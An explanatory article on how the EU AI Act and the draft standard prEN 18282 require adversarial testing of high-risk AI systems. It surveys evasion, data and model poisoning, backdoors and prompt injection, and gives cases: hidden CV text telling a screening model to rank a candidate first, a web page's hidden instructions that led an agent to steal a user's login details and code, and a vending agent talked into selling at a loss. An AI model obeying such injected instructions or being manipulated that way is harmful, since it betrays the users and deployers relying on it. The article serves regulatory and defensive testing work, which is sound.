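# Adversarial testing of high-risk AI systems under regulation

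## High-risk AI and the inputs that fool it

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out whether someone could manipulate it. The tester acts as someone with something to gain, such as a loan applicant who wants a better score or a job candidate who wants to get past a screening program. Software usually generates the attacks, often in large numbers, and the tester records which ones work. The practice grew out of academic research on image recognition and is now entering product regulation, most visibly in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 requires certain "high-risk" systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs.

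The Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. A lender feeds an applicant's details into a model that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The applicant can do little about some of those details, such as an old default on file with a credit bureau, but supplies or controls others. Someone who falls just short of approval could overstate their income, describe a holiday loan as a loan for home repairs, or move a card balance elsewhere for the week in which the lender looks. None of these changes makes repayment more likely, but they could raise the score past the lender's threshold and turn a refusal into an approval without altering the model.

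Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, measured the effect of such changes. They trained models on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform, and then attacked them. The attacks could alter only what an applicant might plausibly change: annual income, the ratio of debt to income, card balances and the share of the credit limit in use, the purpose of the loan, and the zip code. The researchers rescaled every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and let the main attacks move each one by at most 0.1. A logistic regression (a standard statistical model for this job) predicted 17,232 defaults on the original test loans and 15,947 on the altered ones, about 7% fewer. Its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one, fell from 0.904 to 0.862; random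 guessing would give 0.5.

That is a moderate effect, and it may overstate or understate the practical risk. These attacks used full knowledge of the model's internals, which an ordinary applicant does not have. A tenth of a feature's range can also be a large change. Incomes in the raw data averaged about $74,000 but ran up to $8.7 million, so the dollar value of the allowed change depends heavily on which extreme values the researchers removed before rescaling. But an average over tens of thousands of loans hides the effect on a single application close to the threshold, which is the case that matters to a cheat.

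### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article as amended in July 2026.

Under the first route, which covers regulated products, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The product must also need an assessment by an independent body before sale. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives medical devices and toys as examples. Software that searches scans for tumours could qualify, as could a component that keeps a robotic toy from injuring a child, if the relevant product law requires the independent assessment. A "safety component" is a part meant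 to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or one whose failure would create such danger. Features that only add convenience or improve performance do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

Machinery was a standard example of this route until the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved machinery into a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation.

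The second route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. It includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, recruitment software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and systems that identify people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. The boundaries of these entries matter to anyone planning tests. The biometric identification entry excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. The credit entry excludes AI for detecting financial fraud, although fraudsters have an obvious motive to attack such models.

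A provider can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider can never use this argument if the system profiles people, which in EU data protection law means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour. A consumer credit score does this almost by definition. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

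Most of those duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a scoring model to banks is a provider, and each bank that scores applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use under its own name is both. The split can make testing awkward, because the provider has to show that the model resists manipulation, but a bank that buys the model decides whether to ask applicants for payslips, and that check may stop more false incomes than any property of the model.

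### The families of attack

Misstating an income is only one way to attack a model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, classifies these attacks, and its main categories also cover the ones that matter for high-risk systems in Europe. The examples below are illustrations.

| Family | What the attacker does | When | Example |
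|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a finished model gives a wrong or unwanted output | During use | An applicant overstates income to gain a better score |
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters examples in the training data | Before deployment | A fraud ring plants false repayment records in data that a lender buys |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model's parameters, or with a ready-made component inside it | Before deployment | A supplier hides a flaw in a face-recognition model that others build on |
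| Confidentiality attack | Extracts information about the training data or the model | Mostly during use | Repeated queries reveal whether one person's loan was in the training data |
| Prompt injection | Places instructions in a language model's input, directly or in a document it reads | During use | A CV contains invisible text telling the screening model to rank the candidate first |

The input used in an evasion attack is called an adversarial example. Article 15 of the Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, explicitly mentions the first four families (European Commission, *Article 15*). It does not mention prompt injection, but its general wording about outsiders who alter a system's outputs is broad enough to cover it.

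The timing in the table shows when the attacker acts. The harm from poisoning usually appears later, once the model is in use. Backdoor attacks happen in both stages. The attacker first adds a pattern to the training data, such as a small sticker in the corner of some photographs, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with a particular answer. Later, during use, the attacker presents an input with the same sticker. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs during use.

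A tester can try evasion and prompt injection on the finished product, because both work through the system's ordinary inputs. But a backdoor may go undetected in every routine test, because no routine test image contains the sticker that triggers it. To look for poisoning, the tester often has to examine the sources of the data and components.

### How researchers discovered adversarial examples

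Spammers were disguising their messages to get past filters long before anyone spoke of adversarial examples, but the weakness of neural networks for images came as a surprise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different answer of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every network and every picture they examined. In one set of illustrations, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

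In experiments on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues showed that ordinary accuracy did little to protect networks from attack. Two small networks misread only 1.64% and 1.54% of the digits in the test set, and none in the training set. Average changes of 0.058 and 0.065 were then enough to make them misread every training digit. Random noise at a strength of 0.1, more than the attack had needed, caused no errors in the same two networks. With noise at a strength of 1, which makes the digits barely readable to a person, the researchers still reported 51% accuracy.

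The smaller of the two networks also erred on 20.3% of the images that the researchers had altered to fool the larger one. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an attack using a substitute model, without access to the real one.

A test set is a sample of the inputs that turn up when nobody is trying to cause trouble, and accuracy is an average over that sample. An attacker does not sample. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct answer, and *A(x)* for all the versions of *x* that the attacker could submit, including *x* itself. The two quantities are then:

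- ordinary accuracy: the probability that *f(x) = y*
- accuracy under attack: the probability that *f(x′) = y* for every *x′* in *A(x)*

The second can never exceed the first, but it can be any amount lower, because a single bad point in *A(x)* is enough to reduce it, however rare such points are. Szegedy and colleagues described these points as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit but that a directed search finds easily.

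*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper, argued that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the right answers. That may be so, but a model that relies on sensible cues can still be easy to game if applicants control those cues. The paper also pointed out that adversarial examples fool simple linear classifiers as well as deep networks. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so a lender cannot avoid the problem merely by keeping its model simple.

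Research on images has shaped the definition of an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines one as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change. This makes sense for photographs, where the error is strange because the change is so small. It fits loan applications poorly, because nobody compares the false form with the true one, and a large lie that the lender cannot check works as well as a small one. For data in tables, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) therefore drops the requirement of resemblance and counts an attack as a valid threat if the altered record is feasible and the attacker can afford it.

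### Manipulation, noise and attack

In discussions of the AI Act, "manipulation" can mean a person manipulating a system, as the applicant with the inflated income does, or a system manipulating people. Adversarial testing concerns only the first. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits weaknesses arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation to similar effect. A chatbot that tricks people in debt into ruinous loans would raise a question under Article 5 even if no one had tampered with it. Both kinds of manipulation can occur in one incident, since an attacker might use prompt injection to make a chatbot deceive its users. An adversarial test would measure how easily the attacker could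 do that.

Adversarial testing is easy to confuse with ordinary robustness testing because machine-learning researchers use the word "robustness" for both. Ordinary robustness testing covers accidents and changed conditions, such as blurred photographs, typing errors, or a hospital replacing its X-ray machine and getting slightly different images. Nolte and colleagues place this under the Act's robustness requirement and resistance to deliberate attack under its cybersecurity requirement. Good results on ordinary robustness tests are weak evidence that a system can resist attack, as the digit experiments showed.

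Niewzwaag and colleagues also tried a cruder corruption on the credit models, pushing some values to the top or bottom of their range without regard to the outcome. It lowered the AUC about as much as the targeted attacks did, to between 0.855 and 0.864 depending on the model, so a tester who looked only at the AUC could not have told the two apart. But it raised the number of predicted defaults, whereas the main targeted attacks lowered it. The cruder corruption would have led lenders to refuse honest applicants, while the targeted attacks would have led them to approve people who were not going to repay.

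## What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accidental errors and deliberate attacks in neighbouring paragraphs, and the 2026 amendment changed neither. In the European Commission's copy of the text, paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for this.

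Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Neither paragraph mentions cybersecurity by name, so Article 15 does not tell providers how to measure resistance to attack.

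Paragraph 4, which covers accidents, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Back-up systems are one permitted way to achieve this. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also prevent biased outputs from feeding into its later inputs.

Paragraph 5, which covers attacks, requires a system to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. The technical defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

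The article does not use the term "adversarial testing". Taken alone, it requires a provider to have defences, and a provider could claim to comply by installing some.

### Where the duty to test comes from

The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers to find out whether the defences work. Under paragraph 6, they must test high-risk systems to ensure that the systems comply with "the requirements set out in this Section", which runs from Article 8 to Article 15 and so includes resilience to attack. Under paragraph 8, testing can happen at any point in development, but some of it must happen before the system goes on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that fit the system's purpose.

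The Act requires metrics and thresholds to be set before testing, but it doesn't specify them. For a credit model, the metric could be the share of refused applications that an attacker can turn into approvals. The highest acceptable share would then be written down before anyone runs an attack, because the Act rules out choosing a threshold afterwards to fit the results.

These requirements probably amount to a duty of adversarial testing for most high-risk systems, because it is hard to see how a test could show resilience to attack without attacking the system. The provider still largely chooses the method. One company might run a broad set of automated attacks, and another might prove mathematically that no small change to an input can alter the output. A third might check only its passwords and servers, which would miss adversarial examples because they require no break-in. The words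 "where appropriate" in Article 15 also let providers argue that a particular attack is irrelevant to their product.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four AI specialists sorted these by whether they addressed a risk specific to AI, a process or a document. Only 27 addressed an AI-specific risk. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were classed as process duties, while 6 of the 8 in Article 15 concerned AI-specific risks. The sorting involved a good deal of judgement, and the four specialists agreed least often on what counted as an AI-specific risk. Still, the results fit the wording of the two articles. Article 9 requires providers to look for risks and test, without naming any attacks, and Article 15 names some attacks but contains no test procedure. Schnitzer and colleagues regard the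 named risks as a minimum, since Article 9 requires providers to look for all known and foreseeable ones.

Article 11 also requires providers to prepare technical documentation before a system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex 4* lists what it must contain, including the testing procedures, the metrics for robustness and for the other requirements, the cybersecurity measures, the test logs, and all test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The dates should help an inspector check whether the thresholds were set before the results were known.

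Smaller companies may provide this documentation on a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment, extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. Companies that use the form must still meet the level of resilience that Article 15 requires and carry out the tests in Article 9.

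The provider must then give some of the results to the customer. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. This partly fills the gap in Article 15, which requires a declaration of accuracy alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the purpose as letting deployers judge whether they can use a system safely in their own setting. For example, a bank that learns from the instructions that a credit model is easy to fool with a false income, but hard to fool with a shifted card balance, knows to ask applicants for proof of income.

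A company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it may not have access to the internals of the model it has to test. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes, and to give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on what information and access they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt from that rule, except for general-purpose AI models.

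### The explicit duty for general-purpose models

The Act does use the phrase "adversarial testing" in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models of the kind behind today's chatbots, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

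The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only in Article 55, which is part of its rules for general-purpose models. This suggests that providers of high-risk systems may choose their testing method. It is weaker evidence that lawmakers meant to exempt them from adversarial testing, because Article 9 requires them to test compliance with every requirement in its section. The difference may also reflect the drafting history, since the rules for general-purpose models were added late in the negotiations.

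The two duties also have different aims. Article 55 testing is meant to find systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice for these models requires every signatory to assess four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. A model could do well in all four assessments and still be vulnerable to a prompt injection hidden in a CV. Companies that build recruitment software on such a model therefore cannot rely on the model's Article 55 results to show that their product meets Article 15.

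Article 55 also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, whereas Article 15 requires an "appropriate" one. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" sets a lower bar, since a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider cannot foresee every threat. They also point out that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act use the same word in both articles, which makes a deliberate difference unlikely.

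### Problems with the wording

Nolte and colleagues find several further difficulties in Article 15. The first is that it separates robustness, which covers accidents, from cybersecurity, which covers attacks. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses "cybersecurity" for protection against both. An EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines put resilience to attack under "technical robustness", but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) still follows the older scheme.

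The distinction between errors and attacks matters less for running tests than for classifying their results. If an applicant types an extra zero into the income field, the model receives the same number whether the zero was a mistake or a lie, and the provider needs to know how the model reacts in either case. But paragraph 4 covers the mistake and requires the system to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 covers the lie and requires it only to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, and suggest this is because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what criminals do.

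The gap may be narrower than it looks, because other articles allow providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, to balance the requirements against one another, and to leave some acceptable risk in place. Those allowances apply to faults as well as attacks, so "as resilient as possible" cannot mean that resilience overrides every other consideration. A clearer difference is that paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures", while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Asking applicants for payslips is an organisational measure. A provider could include this check in the instructions for use, which deployers must take organisational measures to follow.

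A second difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. A credit-scoring system includes the model, the application form, the software that cleans the data, the links to credit bureaus and perhaps a rule that sends odd cases to a human. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system.

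Testing components separately helps locate a weakness, but adding up the results could overstate or understate the weakness of the whole system. A model that accepts any income figure without checking it may be harmless in a system that takes incomes directly from the tax office. Two components that each work as designed can also fail together, for instance if the cleaning software silently replaces a missing default record with an average value, and an applicant learns how to make the record go missing. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that components can depend on one another in this way. Article 9 requires providers to test "high-risk AI systems", so at least some attacks should go through the whole system, by the route a real applicant would use.

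The third problem is the word "consistently". The Act does not define consistent performance or specify how to measure it. Nolte and colleagues discuss one option, variance, which measures how far a result moves around its average over time. Low variance would count as consistency, but how low depends on the context, and some variation is unavoidable.

Variance alone is a poor measure of security. A model that every attacker can fool every month has zero variance. Repeating the same attacks each month would also produce stable results, even as attackers moved on to better ones. Performance can decline without any change to the system because attackers learn. A sensible reading of "consistently" would therefore have providers update the attacks as well as repeat them. Article 9 supports this reading by describing risk management as a continuous process with regular review, but it does not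 specify how often providers should repeat the tests.

Providers also choose their own accuracy metrics, which can affect how robust a system looks. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered data, so a metric that barely reacts to the alterations will show a small drop. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", by analogy with companies that pick whichever fairness measure makes them look best. A poor choice of metric can also mislead without bad intent. In the credit experiments of Niewzwaag and colleagues, targeted attacks could not be distinguished from crude corruption by AUC alone.

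Finally, the third part of paragraph 5 applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities", another term that the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the AI model is replaced with rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it was specific to AI. This test works well for the barely visible pixel changes that fool image classifiers, but badly for loan applications. A false income gets past a hand-written rule that approves everyone above a certain income as easily as it gets past a trained model, so under this test the lie would not exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. Yet a falsified application plainly fits the Act's description of an adversarial example, an input designed to make the model err. It is safer to start from the attacks that the paragraph names than to use the thought experiment to exclude any of them.

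### When the attacker is allowed to use the system

The Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker, but many people with a motive to manipulate a high-risk system have permission to use it in some way. A loan applicant who overstates an income has the bank's permission to fill in the form. A loan officer who keeps re-entering an application with slightly different figures until the score passes has permission to operate the system itself. In one passage, Nolte and colleagues give the phrase as "malicious third parties", which would make motive the test, whereas the Act's wording concerns permission.

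The applicant probably counts as unauthorised, because the bank has authorised only truthful applications. The list of attacks in paragraph 5 supports this reading. It includes adversarial examples, which usually arrive through the ordinary input channel, often from someone entitled to use it. If a right to submit inputs were enough to make a person authorised, the paragraph would not cover many of the attacks it lists.

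The loan officer is a harder case because the officer works for the deployer and is hardly a "third party" to it, though re-entering false figures exceeds the officer's authority just as clearly. Paragraph 4 might cover this case, since it applies to interaction with "natural persons", authorised or not. Gardhouse and colleagues read robustness as including deliberate attempts by users to get around a system's safeguards. Nolte and colleagues confine paragraph 4 to unintentional causes, which better fits the words "errors, faults or inconsistencies".

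Article 9 provides a stronger basis for testing against insiders. It requires risk management to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It is easy to foresee that a loan officer with a sales target might adjust the figures. So even if paragraph 5 does not cover insiders, a provider would struggle to justify leaving them out of its risk assessment, and therefore out of its tests.

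Lawmakers were more explicit about users in the 2026 amendment than in Article 15. The amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system that could foreseeably produce such material needs safeguards, and according to the amendment's recitals these must allow for users who foreseeably try to circumvent them. But the ban came two years later and concerns a different problem, so it is weak evidence of what "unauthorised third parties" meant in 2024. No court has settled the question, and the Article 15 duty does not yet apply.

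### AI agents

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as browsing, sending messages or buying things, with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list of attacks in paragraph 5 fits agents badly. The listed attacks tamper with data, a model or an input at a particular point. An attacker could instead lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless but together cause damage.

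In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These customers were using the machine as intended, by talking to it, and did not have to break into anything or tamper with the model.

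The criticism is partly right, but some attacks on agents do fit the list. Gardhouse and colleagues report that hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details and code. Such a page is an input designed to make a model err. The list is also open-ended, since the defences "shall include" measures against the named attacks, and the opening sentence of paragraph 5 covers any exploitation of a vulnerability by an unauthorised outsider. The greater danger is practical, because a provider that works down the list may test one input at a time and never try a conversation of fifty messages.

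Gardhouse and colleagues see a partial answer in the duty to assess foreseeable misuse, whose definition expressly includes interaction with other AI systems. Once a provider knows that customers will haggle with an agent, it must consider what could happen when they do. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools and permissions that the deployer gives it. A provider that builds on another company's model also needs that company to disclose the model's weaknesses.

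Pass marks are also hard to set. For a credit model, a tester can eventually compare predictions with repayments. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities can each support a different decision. If no single answer is correct, it is harder to tell when an attacker has caused a wrong one. The tester could still measure whether adding irrelevant text to a request moves an applicant up the queue.

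Article 15 applies to an agent only if it is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service will not be enough if the other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

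### Credit for other cybersecurity work

Providers may be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 with work done under two other EU laws. One is the Cybersecurity Act, which provides for certificates and statements of conformity for digital products and services. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system with such a certificate counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate that covers only encryption and access control would not show that a face-recognition model resists adversarial examples.

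Nolte and colleagues see a conflict here, because the certificates rest on the broader definition of cybersecurity, which includes accidents. This should do little harm in practice, since a certificate that covers both accidents and attacks can still prove resistance to attacks. But providers can't assume that it also proves robustness under paragraph 4, because Article 42 gives credit only for cybersecurity.

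The second law is the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as software and connected toys. A manufacturer that meets them issues an EU declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product complies. The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph on this law to Article 42. A high-risk system that satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act is now "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

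According to the recitals, the new paragraph only repeats an existing rule to make it more visible and does not change the relationship between the two laws. Under that rule, both the product and the manufacturer's processes must meet the security requirements, and the manufacturer gets credit only for the parts of Article 15 that its declaration covers. A manufacturer that wants credit for resistance to data poisoning or adversarial examples therefore still needs evidence to support that part of its declaration, but it can do the work once for both laws.

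### Dates and existing systems

The original Act would have applied these duties to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the first of the original deadlines.

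Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and guidance that would make phrases like "appropriate level" testable were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had originally requested the standards by 30 April 2025. Lawmakers argued in the recitals that without them, compliance would have cost much more than expected.

The duties may also shrink for regulated products. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. Any such limit must not lower the overall level of protection.

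The duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. A credit model that a company first sells in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the tests in Article 9. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

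The exemption covers some of the systems that most need new tests, because attackers have more time to study a design that never changes. How many systems stay exempt in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change. For example, lenders retrain credit models on new data, and the amendment does not settle whether retraining alone would end the exemption.

### Fines

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its obligations for high-risk systems, including the duties to test and document, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, for instance by leaving failed tests out of a report, can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Member states set the detailed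 rules on penalties.

Fines for smaller firms are capped at the lower of the two amounts, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million for breaching the testing duties, down from €15 million. The amendment also allows fines for companies that fail to provide the cooperation and technical access required by Article 25.

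The Commission's AI Office has extra powers over some systems, mainly those whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give it access to a system. If the company refuses to submit to an investigation or inspection, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it complies.

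## How European standards specify the tests and who checks them

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and leaves each provider to work out what that means for its own system. A harmonised standard should supply much of the missing detail. A European standards body writes it at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider that does so gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

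The standard meant for attacks on high-risk systems is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. It is intended to support Article 15(5), the paragraph on deliberate attacks. The two bodies sent the draft to their national members for comment on 7 May 2026. According to a mid-2026 catalogue entry, this stage had been due in August 2025. The entry lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date and marks the draft "not harmonised".

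Publication alone will not change that label, because the Commission still has to cite the standard. If the January date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months with the final text before their duties begin on 2 December 2027.

CEN and CENELEC sell the full draft. The free sample contains the contents list, the introduction and most of the definitions, so the public can see the order of the steps but not how demanding each one is.

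### From circumstances to measures

The draft turns "appropriate" into a sequence, with one clause for each step. For a credit model, the sequence might run like this:

1. **Circumstances (clause 6).** The provider describes where the system operates and which assets need protection. Here, applicants fill in an online form, nobody verifies their income, and the assets include the model and its training data.
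2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The provider looks for weaknesses specific to AI, and finds that the score rises steeply with stated income.
3. **Threats (clause 8).** Applicants just below the lender's threshold have a reason to overstate their income.
4. **Risks (clause 9).** The provider weighs how likely this is against how much damage it would do, and decides whether to accept the risk.
5. **Measures (clause 10).** If the risk is too high, the provider chooses defences, such as a check against payslips.
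6. **Verification (clause 11).** The provider tests whether the defences work.
7. **Documentation (clause 12).** The provider records all of this and passes the relevant parts to the bank in the instructions for use.

The draft's results feed into the risk management system that Article 9 already requires, not a separate one. The sequence gives every test a written reason, which should make it harder for a provider to run only a few convenient attacks. But the sequence depends heavily on its early steps. A provider that overlooks a vulnerability under clause 7 will probably never test for it, and one that accepts a risk too readily under clause 9 may see no need to test it.

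Clause 10, the longest of these, covers the five kinds of problem named in Article 15(5). It divides the defences against each into five functions: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control (limiting the damage from an attack over time). Generative AI, which includes the language models behind many recruitment tools, has a single heading without this breakdown.

The draft also covers organisational solutions, so a payslip check fits into it more easily than into Article 15(5).

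### What the testing clause covers

Clause 11 is titled "Verification and testing requirements". It begins with general requirements, followed by a heading on "life cycle triggers", presumably the events that call for a new round of tests. Separate headings then cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, "model or algorithm exploitation testing", and "composite and red-team testing". In red-team testing, people act as attackers and try to defeat the system any way they can. The last heading is "acceptance criteria".

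Only adversarial testing has its own subheadings, which cover general requirements, the choice of relevant attacks, the design and execution of the tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

These headings go much further than the Act. A provider that checked only its passwords and servers would probably not have followed clause 11.

However, clause 11 is short and fits on pages 36 to 40 of the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The heading for acceptance criteria shares page 40 with the heading for red-team testing and the first three headings of the documentation clause. That leaves room for only a few sentences on acceptance criteria, far too few to set separate pass marks for credit models, face recognition and medical devices. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate, and some of these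 may be in clause 10. Even so, the provider will most likely set the pass marks.

### Small perturbations and large lies

The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The draft repeats this phrase in its scope but defines the term more narrowly, as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is artificial noise that misleads an image recognition system.

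Several realistic attacks do not fit both descriptions. An applicant who doubles their stated income has designed an input to cause a mistake, but the change is not small. Someone who wears large patterned glasses to defeat face recognition also changes much of the image. Another problem is that the definition compares the input with a typical one rather than with the truth. An applicant with an unusually low income who claims an average one makes the application more typical.

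The draft also defines a second term, "model evasion", that could close the gap. It means any attack that lets an attacker alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change to the input. The heading for defences in clause 10 covers "adversarial attacks or model evasion", so it includes large changes. The heading in clause 11 is only "adversarial testing", and a note to the definitions ties adversarial attacks to adversarial examples. A provider reading the headings and definitions literally could defend against large changes but test only small ones.

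Taking the list of attacks from a standard would be risky, because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, and the Act covers every input designed to cause a mistake. A provider would do better to take its list from the Act's wording, at least until the final text settles the point.

Hidden instructions in a CV do not raise this problem. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, and neither definition mentions size.

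Other definitions also affect what a provider has to test:

- **Data poisoning** includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use. A recruitment assistant that looks up company documents before ranking candidates would need tests of those documents as well as of its training data.
- **Model flaws**, which the Act leaves undefined, are weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. They can include insufficient constraints on its behaviour.
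- **Cybersecurity** means resilience against "malicious third parties", a phrase that the draft takes from one of the Act's recitals. The draft's introduction instead uses "unauthorized third parties", as Article 15 does. These passages leave it unclear whether motive or permission decides who counts as an attacker.

### When a technique is out of reach

Some techniques will not work for some systems. Proving mathematically that no small change to an input can alter the output may be feasible for a simple credit model but far from feasible for a large language model. The draft's introduction allows the provider to use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation.

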